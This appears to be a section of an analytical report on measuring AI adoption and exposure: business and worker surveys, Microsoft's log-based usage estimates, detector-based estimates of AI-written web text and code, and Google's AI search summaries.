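These figures can differ widely even if everyone answers correctly. In a hypothetical town with nine shops of five staff each and a hospital with 955, only the hospital uses AI, and a fifth of its staff work with it. There, 10% of employers use AI, 96% of workers have an employer that uses it, and 19% of workers use it themselves, but none of these figures includes the hospital's patients, who may also be affected.

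The difference between 10% and 96% comes from weighting. A firm-weighted rate counts every firm equally, and an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees. The choice matters a lot in the United States because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. The table combines Allen's figures on firm size with adoption rates for each size. The rates for the two larger groups come from the Census Bureau's spring 2026 data, and those for the two smaller groups are illustrative.

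| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% |

To get the firm-weighted rate, multiply each adoption rate by the share of firms and add the results:

(0.95 × 17) + (0.026 × 25) + (0.015 × 32) + (0.009 × 37) = 17.6, or about 18%.

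For the employment-weighted rate, use the shares of employment instead:

(0.266 × 17) + (0.076 × 25) + (0.097 × 32) + (0.562 × 37) = 30.3, or about 30%.

The result is close to the Census Bureau's own. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a detailed AI questionnaire that the Bureau added to its survey that winter. It found that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment.

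Weighting therefore explains the first 12 to 14 points of the spread but not the 78%, because the calculation above would give only 66% even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI. Weighting cannot fully explain the executives' answers either. In the Atlanta survey, 69.4% of firms used AI before any weighting. That sample has many more large firms than the Census Bureau's, but applying the rates in the table to its mix of sizes gives only about 27%. The executives therefore reported using AI more than twice as often as firms of similar size did in the Census survey.

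Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the question the executives answered, which had seven categories, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning, as well as large language models. Allen also suggests that businesses may read the Census question as being about significant use, that executives know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Bureau's form, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI.

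John Haltiwanger, a co-author of the Census study, gives more weight to the mix of firms. In the Richmond Fed interview *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026), he says that the Census data show rates of 50% to 70% for larger firms in sectors that use AI heavily, and come close to the executive surveys once firm size and industry match. Industry mix may well explain part of the gap. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports employment-weighted use of 60% to 70% for very large firms in information, professional services and finance, so a sample of only those firms would still fall short of 78%.

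The two surveys also give figures for workers that are hard to reconcile. Bonney and colleagues asked firms whether their workers used AI for any tasks, and the firms that said yes employed 41% of the workforce. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI, which is very unlikely. The survey of individuals includes government staff and self-employed people, which may account for some of the discrepancy. The more likely explanation is that many firms don't know what their staff use.

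The employment-weighted rate is probably the better indicator of how many non-users deal with an adopting firm, since firms with more employees usually have more customers. It is only a proxy, though, because the number of customers per employee varies. A utility with a few thousand staff can serve millions of households, while a staffing agency of the same size may serve a few dozen companies.

### Sectors and the latest rate

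Where people encounter AI also depends on the sector. Allen reports the share of firms using AI, from the Census survey at the end of 2025, and the share of workers using generative AI, from the Real-Time Population Survey in November 2025.

| Sector | Firms using AI | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information (publishing, software, telecoms) | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
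| Finance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Accommodation and food services | 8% | 21% |

The sectors fall in almost the same order in both columns, although different people answered different questions, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage. People who don't use chatbots still have to deal with some of these sectors. Nearly everyone needs a bank and many people rent a home, and AI use in finance and real estate is well above the national average. Restaurants and hotels are near the bottom. The Census Bureau put retail at around 14% in the spring of 2026. Even in the information sector, more than six in ten businesses were not using AI in November 2025, according to EIG.

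AI use has grown faster in health care than across all businesses. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, while the rate for all businesses rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. A clinic that uses AI only for billing counts towards the 27.6%, so these figures do not show whether AI is used in treatment.

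In the latest national figures, 25.0% of businesses use AI and 28.2% expect to be using it within six months, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune report on Goldman Sachs's tracking of AI adoption. Adoption is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The national rate is 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. Growth has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees.

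*The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) plots the Bureau's figures by firm size up to early October. Averaged over six surveys, the adoption rate was 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% for those with 50 to 99. The rates for all smaller groups were between 21% and 24%. Putting these rates into the weighting calculation, with 23% for firms under 50 employees, gives an adoption rate of about 23% when weighted by firms and 34% when weighted by employment.

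Willison also found that the Bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, because of an executive order that renames AI. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this is the new name for artificial intelligence. The examples also changed, and now include forecasting, pricing and customer service. In the new version, 13.9% of businesses did not know whether they used it, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has established that the new name is the reason. An unfamiliar term could lower the measured rate, and more concrete examples could raise it by reminding firms of tools they had forgotten. The 25.0% figure came out after this change, so its small rise from early October may not reflect more use of AI.

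### What adopting firms do with AI

The extra Census Bureau questionnaire that Bonney and colleagues analysed is the best source on how much adopting firms use AI. About 117,000 businesses answered it between November 2025 and February 2026, roughly 10% of those that received it. The Bureau asked about 15 business functions, including customer service, finance and human resources.

Adopting firms most often used AI for sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and least often for distribution, production and sourcing. Most (57%) used it in three or fewer functions. Marketing also ranked first in Eurostat's data, so a customer of an adopting firm is most likely to encounter AI through an advertisement or a product description. These affect the customer much less than a decision about a loan or a claim would.

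Bonney and colleagues also asked what workers did with AI. Workers used it for tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function, so at least 5% of firms had staff using AI but did not count themselves as users. The most common uses of generative AI were writing and editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Two thirds of the firms using AI said that it only helped people with existing tasks. Among firms that had handed tasks over to AI, 71% had done so for only a small number of tasks. Only 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of AI.

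In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a set of slides on the Census data, Jarmin notes that AI adopters who reported changes mentioned replacing tasks, equipment or software, but so far not workers. Software replacement is easy to overlook, yet it directly affects people who don't use chatbots. When a letting agent swaps an ordinary tenant database for one with AI built in, the tenants begin to encounter AI without doing anything, and the agent's staff may barely notice the difference.

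The largest companies have adopted AI most often, but few have integrated it deeply. A study of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, found that 11% had integrated AI deeply into their core business processes in 2025, four times the share in 2022, according to MarketScale's *Only 11% of S&P 500 firms have deeply integrated AI*. Another 10% were using it to produce goods or deliver services.

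Surveys with looser tests of adoption report much higher figures. McKinsey, a consulting firm, found in mid-2026 that nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. By this test, a company with 100,000 staff counts if one marketing team regularly uses AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that McKinsey weighted the 1,719 responses by each country's contribution to the world economy, and that 36% of respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The result describes large organisations and can't be read as a share of all firms.

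Payment records don't depend on what survey respondents know or remember. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. Benaich gives Ramp's figure for September 2026 as 55.9%. The records cover only Ramp's customers, more than 85,000 US businesses, although the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses. Businesses that chose Ramp's service could easily be keener on new software than the average plumbing firm or care home.

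Payment records also miss AI that a firm gets without paying extra. Ramp's economist Kharazian writes in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that his data probably undercount Google's Gemini, because businesses can use it at no extra cost through their existing Google office software. Payment records can also count a firm as an adopter when it buys a chatbot subscription that nobody uses. Neither payment records nor surveys reliably detect AI that arrives in an update to software the firm already had.

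People spend less time using AI than the headline adoption rates might suggest. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed the American evidence as of June 2026 and concluded that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

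### What workers do, with or without their employer

Surveys of workers are the other source of evidence, and non-users are often these workers' customers. The share of US workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The column draws on the Real-Time Population Survey and summarises a working paper by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), which used almost 14,000 responses from workers to measure use by occupation and type of task.

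The researchers first asked people for their occupation. They then showed each person the ten most important tasks in that occupation, taken from a US Labor Department database, and asked which the person did and which AI regularly helped with. Earlier research had mostly relied on "exposure scores", which are predictions of how well AI could do a job, while this survey checked whether workers were using it in practice.

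They describe use as widespread but shallow. At least one worker in five uses AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half of workers use it in only 40%. Adoption is shallower still for individual tasks. More than 40% of tasks have adoption rates above 20%, but fewer than 3% have rates above 50%, and none has a rate above 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different parts of the job. "Shallow" here means that many people who do a task still do it without AI. It doesn't describe how much AI contributes when they do use it.

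The highest rates are in computing, with 87.3% for computer and information research scientists. Personal financial advisers are near or above 80%, so people who pay for financial advice may well be getting some of it from an adviser who consulted AI. The lowest rates are in hands-on or face-to-face work, such as animal care (5.3%), reception (7.6%) and practical nursing (10.4%). Workers reported no AI use for driving trucks, presenting menus or collecting specimens from patients. Many services that people without chatbots receive, such as a blood test or a restaurant meal, therefore still involve little use of generative AI by the person providing them.

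Exposure scores explain roughly half of the variation in AI use between occupations, but they are far off for some occupations that matter to the public. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries use AI, compared with a predicted 61%. Bick and colleagues attribute gaps like this to sensitive records, privacy rules and the cost of mistakes. Among special education teachers, 70.9% use it, about twice the predicted share. Forecasts of which public-facing jobs AI could help with are therefore a poor substitute for surveying the people who do them. These rates cover only generative AI, so a receptionist counted as a non-user may still spend all day on a phone system that uses AI to route calls.

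Much workplace use of AI happens without the employer's involvement. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 9,800 employees in Germany between July and December 2024 for *Low Barriers, High Stakes*. In the survey, 64% used AI tools at work, but only about 20% used them often or always. Only about a third of the users said their employer had introduced the tool they relied on most. German surveys of firms put adoption lower, at 10% to 27%, and informal use by staff probably explains part of the difference.

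The 64% isn't comparable with the American 41% or 45%, because Arntz and colleagues asked about AI of all kinds, including translation tools, speech recognition, diagnostic software and robots that work beside people. The American figures cover only generative AI. Bick and his co-authors report that when surveys ask workers comparable questions, Americans use AI at work more than Europeans do.

Among German employees whose main AI tool came from their employer, about 45% used AI often or always, compared with 23% of those who had found their own tool. Employees with employer-provided tools also took part in more training and were more likely to work under AI-based supervision. The two kinds of use carry different risks for customers. A hospital that introduces a diagnostic tool can test it, train staff and keep records of what it does. If a clerk pastes a complaint into a free chatbot to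 draft a reply, the organisation may have no record that AI was involved, and the person who complained has nobody to ask about how it was used.

Arntz and colleagues also asked about AI that manages people, one of the few ways a worker can be subject to AI without using it. Among employees who used AI at work, 3.3% said that AI regularly assigned their tasks, 2.5% that it set their working hours and 0.9% that it evaluated their performance. These figures exclude employees who do not use AI tools, so they do not measure how often software sets the shifts of cleaners or warehouse workers in that group.

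## Usage logs and AI-text detectors

Surveys depend on what people and managers notice and remember, a problem researchers can avoid by studying records instead. Usage logs show who visited an AI service, and detectors estimate how much of a collection of text or code is AI-generated. Logs measure direct use, so they mainly help estimate how many people don't use AI tools at all. Detectors come closer to measuring indirect exposure, because people who don't use chatbots can still read an AI-generated press release or plumber's website.

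### How Microsoft turns visits into a national percentage

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimate based on logs, AI User Share, which is the share of people aged 15 to 64 in a country who use generative AI tools. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation for 147 countries and regions. It starts with telemetry (usage data that software automatically sends to its maker), mostly from Windows computers, which shows which users visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's own Copilot.

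The rest of the calculation extends this figure from Windows users to everyone of working age. In an invented country, it could go as follows:

1. Of the active Windows users who share their data, 35% visited at least one of the AI services.
2. Many people have no computer, so Microsoft multiplies by a factor for device access. If the factor is 0.8, then 0.35 × 0.8 = 28% of working-age people use AI on a computer.
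3. Microsoft sees little of what people do on phones, so it assumes that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same way as web traffic in general. If the mobile factor is 0.5, another 14% use AI on a phone.
4. Some people do both, and adding 28% and 14% would count them twice. Microsoft estimates the overlap as 0.28 × 0.14 = 3.9% and subtracts it, which leaves 38%.

The overlap in step 4 is correct only if people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues accept that they probably are more likely, so they expect the final figure to be slightly too high. The error could be large in the invented country, where the answer would be 28% instead of 38% if everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer.

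To calculate the device factor, Microsoft counts active Windows devices, divides by Windows' market share to estimate the total number of computers and tablets, and divides again by the working-age population. It then rescales the results so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. The factor of 0.8 is therefore a position on this scale and does not mean that 80% of people own a computer.

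Microsoft leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month, so that people who barely use their computers don't lower the estimated share of AI users. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that the 90 minutes cover all the activity Microsoft tracks, not just AI use, and that a single visit to an AI service is enough to count someone as a user. The measure therefore counts a person who tried ChatGPT once the same as one who uses it all day.

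Windows users can refuse to send this data, and in parts of Europe the great majority do. Where the share of users who send data is below the global average, Microsoft mixes the country's own result with the global one. If a country's share is half the average, each result gets half the weight, so a country where 40% of observed users visited AI services, against 16% worldwide, would be counted as 28%. This makes estimates from small samples less erratic, but it lowers them for countries where many people use AI and few share data.

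Blending with the global average may explain why Denmark ranks much lower in Microsoft's figures than in Eurostat's. Denmark had the highest rate of generative AI use in the EU in Eurostat's 2025 survey, at 48.4%. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put it at 28.7% for the second half of 2025, behind eight other EU countries. Misra and colleagues had earlier described Denmark as below the level its income would predict, and suggested public attitudes, education and regulation as possible reasons. Eurostat and Microsoft cover different ages and measure different things, but those differences apply to every EU country, so they don't explain why Denmark drops so far down the list.

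### The latest figures

Microsoft's estimate for the world rose from 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 18.8% in the second. The table shows how the estimate has grown.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
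| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |

Most of the second-quarter figures come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's release. It repeats the first-quarter number for the United Arab Emirates, so the 73.3% comes from RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. The American rate rose by 1.7 points, more than the world's, but the United States stayed in 21st place, which is presumably why the trade publication MediaPost headlined its story *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026).

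AI User Share also covers many lower-income countries that have no comparable national survey. For the first half of 2025, Misra and colleagues estimated that 7.8% of working-age people in Kenya and 13.4% in Peru used AI. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet access, an average of 9% of people used it. Among people in those countries who were online, the average was 23%, slightly higher than among internet users in the rest of the world. The researchers conclude that the main barrier in these countries is internet access rather than lack of interest.

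Microsoft's estimates of AI use are weakest for countries where few people own a computer. Computer owners there are likely to be students and office workers, and Microsoft has to infer from them what everyone else does on a phone. Some countries, including Nigeria, Ghana and Mali, have no estimate of their own, so Microsoft gave all three the same regional average of 8.71%.

The American figure varies widely within the country. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated it for every county and found 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. If that is right, about five in six working-age people in rural America don't use these tools. The highest rates are in college towns. Williamsburg, Virginia, home to the College of William & Mary, ranks first at 73.7%, according to Fortune (2026).

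Many rural counties have too few Windows users for Microsoft to measure directly. The researchers' model fills the gap with data from neighbouring counties, the rest of the state, and the ages of the residents. For Harding County in New Mexico, with 635 people, the estimate is based almost entirely on this other data. The rural figure is therefore partly a prediction that places with older, scattered populations use less AI. The team tested the model by removing one state at a time and predicting its counties from the others, and the predictions came close to the full model's results. This shows that the model is consistent, but nobody has independent county data to check its accuracy.

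### Why the American figure is lower than Pew's

Microsoft's 31.3% covers January to March 2026, and Pew's survey, in which 49% of adults said they use chatbots, took place that February. The true gap is wider than 18 points because Pew included people aged 65 and over, only 23% of whom use chatbots, while Microsoft leaves them out. Without them, Pew's figure would be about 57%, assuming they make up a little over a fifth of adults.

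Phones probably explain much of the gap. Microsoft assumes people split their AI use between phones and computers the same way they split the rest of their time online. If phones account for a larger share of Americans' chatbot use than of their ordinary browsing, the estimate is too low. For example, Windows logs don't include someone who only talks to Meta's assistant in WhatsApp on a phone.

The two measures also cover different periods. Pew asked whether people "ever use" a chatbot, so someone who opens ChatGPT a few times a year could say yes. Microsoft would count that person only if they opened it during the period it measured. People who refuse to share data may also differ from those who agree. If they tend to know more about software, they may use AI more.

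Other errors lead to overestimates. The overlap assumption raises Microsoft's figure, and so does leaving out people who rarely use their computers. Survey answers can be wrong in either direction, since some people exaggerate their AI use, while others hide it at work for fear of being judged.

Pew's figure is the better guide to how many Americans use chatbots, because Pew drew a random sample and asked about use on any device. Microsoft's is better for tracking change, because Microsoft repeats a similar calculation every few months and can pick up sudden shifts that an annual survey would miss. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, Microsoft's estimate for China rose from 8% to 20% within months, although Misra and colleagues warn that their data for China is incomplete.

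### What the logs leave out

AI User Share counts visits to AI services, so it can't measure embedded AI. Someone of working age who read an AI summary and had a card payment scored for fraud, but used no other AI that day, would have visited none of the 19 services. Microsoft would correctly count that person as a non-user, because the measure concerns direct use. The 67% of working-age Americans whom Microsoft does not count as users therefore include people whom AI reaches in other ways.

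The number of people in a chatbot site's usage logs could fall even as AI use spread. If phone makers built a chatbot's functions into the keyboard, many people might use AI more often but stop opening the separate site, so they would no longer appear in its logs.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports about their own services, and these have the same limitation. Unlike Microsoft, these companies have the conversations themselves and can sort them by subject. The Anthropic Economic Index, for instance, matches conversations with Claude to the tasks of different occupations. But each company has data only on its own customers and can't tell whether an OpenAI account and a Google account belong to the same person.

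An AI company's logs can also contain requests from other businesses' software. If an insurer's program sends a customer's claim to a model for assessment, the log records a request from the insurer, and the customer whose claim is at stake is not counted as a user. A figure for users of Google's Gemini chatbot likewise leaves out people who only see AI summaries in Google's search results.

### Estimating AI text from word counts

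Anyone can come across AI-written text, so measuring how common it is gives some idea of how much non-users are exposed to it. Estimating the share of AI-written text in a large collection is easier than judging whether a single document is AI-written, because AI models use some words much more often than people do, and the difference shows up in word counts across thousands of documents.

Suppose a certain word appears in 1% of documents that people wrote and in 11% of documents that AI wrote. In a new collection it appears in 3%. If AI had written none of the collection, the figure would be 1%, and if it had written everything, the figure would be 11%. The observed 3% is a fifth of the way from 1% to 11%, so AI wrote about 20% of the documents:

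(3 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1) = 0.2

If a word's rate is 1% in human-written documents and 11% in AI-written ones, a collection that is 80% human-written and 20% AI-written would have a rate of 0.8 + 2.2 = 3%. An estimate from one word could be misleading, so researchers use many words and find the AI-written share that best fits all of them. They take the human rates from documents written before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the AI rates from documents they generate with a model.

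Both rates can go out of date. If people have picked up the word from reading AI text and now use it in 2% of what they write themselves, the same 3% implies an AI share of 1 ÷ 9, or 11%. If newer models use the word in only 6% of their documents, it implies 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. A researcher who kept the old rates would report 20% in both cases.

### Company, consumer and official writing

In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), Liang, Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of method to four types of writing from January 2022 to September 2024. Their figures include text that AI wrote or revised.

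| Type of writing | Documents | AI-assisted share by late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Company press releases | 537,413 | up to 24% |
| Consumers' complaints about financial companies | 687,241 | about 18% |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | nearly 14% |
| Job postings by small firms | 304.3 million from firms of all sizes | just below 10% |

Most of this AI-assisted writing reaches people who don't use chatbots. Job seekers read the postings, and newspaper readers see parts of the press releases in articles. The public also sends complaints to institutions, so a clerk who avoids AI may spend part of the day answering letters written with its help.

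*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) tests the method on consumer complaints from before ChatGPT. The method estimated an AI share of 1.8% when the true share was zero, and 4.6% when it was 2.5%. An error of two points is small relative to a result of 18%, but large relative to the estimate of about 3% for LinkedIn job postings from firms of all sizes. For those postings, the rise compared with postings from before ChatGPT is more reliable evidence than the estimate itself.

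Liang and colleagues found that growth in the use of AI for institutional writing levelled off in 2024. They suggest that most people inclined to use AI for such writing had already started, or that newer models had become harder to detect. Word counts alone can't show which explanation is right. The data also stops more than two years ago, so the figures are better read as evidence that AI had entered institutional writing by 2024 than as current rates.

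### Web pages and news

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough recent estimate for the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They used 5.1 million pages from January 2019 to August 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies much of the web. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

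Some studies use detectors that judge each page, and these make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a human-written page that the detector flags as AI, and a false negative is an AI page that it misses. Researchers can correct for both if they know how often each happens. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human pages and catches 80% of AI pages. If it flags 8% of a collection, the true AI share is (8 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 4%. If it flags 50%, the true share is 60%. Uncorrected figures are therefore too high when AI text is rare and too low when it is common.

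The same example shows why a detector can be good enough for studying a collection and still be unsafe for accusing a person. When AI wrote 4% of the pages, out of every hundred pages the detector flags 3.2 written by AI and 4.8 written by people, so people wrote 60% of the flagged pages.

Visokay and colleagues estimated the detectors' false positives from pages archived before 2022, when AI text was rare, and their false negatives from test collections of known origin. Open Pangram, one of the two main detectors, wrongly flagged fewer pages on government and university sites than the other, Binoculars, but more on commercial sites. Binoculars caught only about 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so the researchers used it only for English pages. Even after correction, their estimates for 2019 ranged from 0.8% to 4.9% in different parts of the web, when the true figure must have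 been close to zero, so later estimates could also be off by a few percentage points.

The correction for false positives also depends on old pages. Nobody has a large collection of recent web pages known to be written without AI, so researchers can't directly check whether human writing has become more like AI writing. The team's statistical model allows for some drift in the error rates since 2022. But if the newest AI models write in ways the test collections don't cover, the detectors will miss more AI text than the statistical model allows for, and the 24% estimate will be too low.

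AI text is least common on the sites that other important sites link to most. The share was 11.6% in the most connected group, which includes Wikimedia, Harvard, the Financial Times and the US tax authority, and 27.5% in the least connected group. The two least connected groups contain 99% of sites and account for almost four-fifths of the growth. These sites belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The share was much lower on government and university addresses than on commercial ones, and higher in English than in other languages, even when the researchers compared similar pages.

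These are shares of pages, and people don't visit pages at random. Someone who reads a national newspaper and the tax authority's site will see less AI text than the 24% suggests, and someone comparing local roofers may see more. The 24% also includes both pages that AI wrote entirely and pages whose owners only asked a chatbot to fix the grammar. Detectors may miss an AI draft that a person has thoroughly rewritten. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how many pages were written or edited with AI, but it probably overstates how many have content that no person thought about.

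Studies of new pages give higher figures than studies of all pages. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, found in 2025 that 74% of 900,000 new web pages included AI content, according to a citation in *DeGenTWeb* (2026). The gap can be this large because most of the web is old. If 10% of web pages contained AI text, and new pages replaced a tenth of the web over a year, with AI text in half of them, the share would rise only to 14%.

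The two measures can also move differently. Visokay and colleagues cite the firm Graphite, which found that the AI share of newly published English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Growth in their own estimate for the whole web sped up over much of the same period. A steady share among new articles would keep raising the whole-web share, but by less each year. Something else must have sped up the growth, such as people publishing more pages, site owners using AI to rewrite old ones, or AI text spreading through pages that are not articles.

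AI text appears to be less common in newspapers. Visokay and colleagues report an audit by Russell and others of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in the summer of 2025. About 9% contained detectable AI use, mostly in small local outlets. Readers of small-town papers, who are often older and less likely to use a chatbot themselves, are therefore more likely to come across AI text than readers of large national papers.

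### Computer code

Detectors work on code too. Daniotti et al. (2026) studied more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 programmers to projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. They looked at functions, short blocks of code that each do one job, in the programming language Python. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new functions by American programmers at the end of 2024. The rate was 23% to 24% in France and Germany, 20% in India, and lower in Russia and China.

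The researchers trained the detector on matching examples of human and AI code. They took functions from 2018, before AI could write good code, and had one AI model describe in English what each function did. A second model then wrote a new function from the description. Using two models kept the second from copying the human version. In tests, given one human and one AI function, the detector rated the AI one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from models released after the data ended, and retraining it on their code improved it.

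Daniotti et al. found that experienced programmers used AI for 27% of their code and newcomers to GitHub for 37%. When they compared each programmer's output over time, going from no AI to using it for 29% of code was associated with 3.6% more contributions. The gain came entirely from experienced programmers. The study covers only public Python projects, which may differ from private code such as a bank's or a hospital's, but the 29% was close to what Microsoft and Amazon had reported for their own work.

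That share is almost certainly far below today's. Since then, programmers have moved from tools that suggest a few lines to agents that carry out whole tasks. Many agents leave a visible trace, so their work can be counted without a detector. Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells a coding assistant, reports that pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Code uploads of all kinds rose by 78% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, to 380 million. These numbers show fast growth but can't be used to calculate a new share, because they leave out code that a person wrote with AI's help and uploaded in the usual way.

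AI-written code affects people who don't use chatbots through the software they use. A woman who checks her balance on a banking app may be relying on functions that AI wrote, even if the app has no AI features. A detector can't show whether AI-written code makes the app better, cheaper or more likely to fail.

### Reviews of phone apps

App store reviews are another source of data that doesn't depend on survey questions. Kraishan (2026), in *The AI Invisibility Effect*, collected 1,484,633 reviews of 422 phone apps from January 2024 to January 2025. Of these apps, 200 (47.4%) had AI features, such as recommendations or generated text, but only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI. Kraishan concludes that AI features often work without users noticing them.

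Kraishan matched popular free apps that have AI features with similar apps that showed no sign of any, so the AI apps were bound to make up about half of the sample. Their 47.4% share therefore doesn't estimate how common AI is among all apps. Across both groups, 11.9% of reviews mentioned AI. If the AI apps received a proportional share of the reviews, and every mention of AI was about one of them, about 25% of their reviews mentioned it.

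Kraishan's program counted a review as mentioning AI if it contained one of 74 words or phrases, including "machine learning", "GPT" and "smart reply". A reviewer who wrote that an app "keeps suggesting the wrong songs" would be complaining about AI without using any of them. Many people who know that an app uses AI write about other things, such as the price, the adverts or a crash. The reviews therefore show that people rarely bring up AI, but they can't be used to estimate how often people notice it.

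Kraishan's data also call for caution, because he reports collecting at most 1,000 reviews per app but an average of 3,518, and both can't be right as described. Apps with AI were rated roughly 0.6 stars lower than the others. The difference reversed once he adjusted for factors including whether reviews mentioned AI, and he takes this to mean that people mark an app down when they recognise the AI in it. But people who dislike an AI feature are more likely to mention it than people who are content with it, so the same pattern would appear even if recognising AI had no effect on ratings.

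## AI summaries in search results: browsing data and experiments

Unlike most embedded AI, AI summaries are easy to see. Google labels them and shows them to people who came for a list of websites, so they are the clearest case of generative AI reaching people who did not ask for it. Researchers can also hide the summaries from some people and see what changes. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults say they read the summaries, and that Google's version, AI Overviews, has more than 2 billion monthly users worldwide.

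### Google's search page in late 2026

Google Search now has two AI features. An AI Overview appears above the ordinary links for searches that Google's systems select automatically. AI Mode has its own tab and replaces the list of links with a conversation. It splits one question into many related searches, writes a single answer with links and accepts follow-up questions (Rijo, *Explaining AI Mode*, 2026). People have to choose AI Mode, so using it is closer to using a chatbot than to reading an AI Overview.

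Moving between ordinary search and AI Mode has become easier. Since August, some summaries on desktop computers have opened at full length, with an "Ask anything" box that leads into AI Mode (Kerns 2026, *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*). In late November, Google changed the AI Mode button on its home page so that it switches between the two kinds of search (Schwartz 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*). The layout may change again, because earlier in November Google tested results pages with no AI Mode tab or follow-up box (Schwartz 2026, *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*).

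Avoiding Google's AI summaries takes more effort than avoiding chatbots, because users cannot turn the summaries off and have to learn a workaround or change search engines. Corbett (2026), in *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It*, found only workarounds, such as adding the code "udm=14" to the address of a search, which makes Google show a plain page of links. Some browser extensions add the code automatically. In early November, Google repeated that it would not offer schools an off switch either (Tangermann, 2026, *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*). The Los Angeles school district then blocked the summaries for students with another company's filter (Bonggolto, 2026, *LAUSD blocks Google AI Overviews for students over privacy and accuracy concerns*).

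### When a summary appears and where its text comes from

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) explain in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that Google's ordinary search system first finds pages that match the query. A version of Google's Gemini model, customised for search, then writes an answer from pages in Google's index and attaches links to its sources. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, because the model works from documents fetched for the question as well as what it learned in training. Google says the links make its summaries less likely to contain invented facts.

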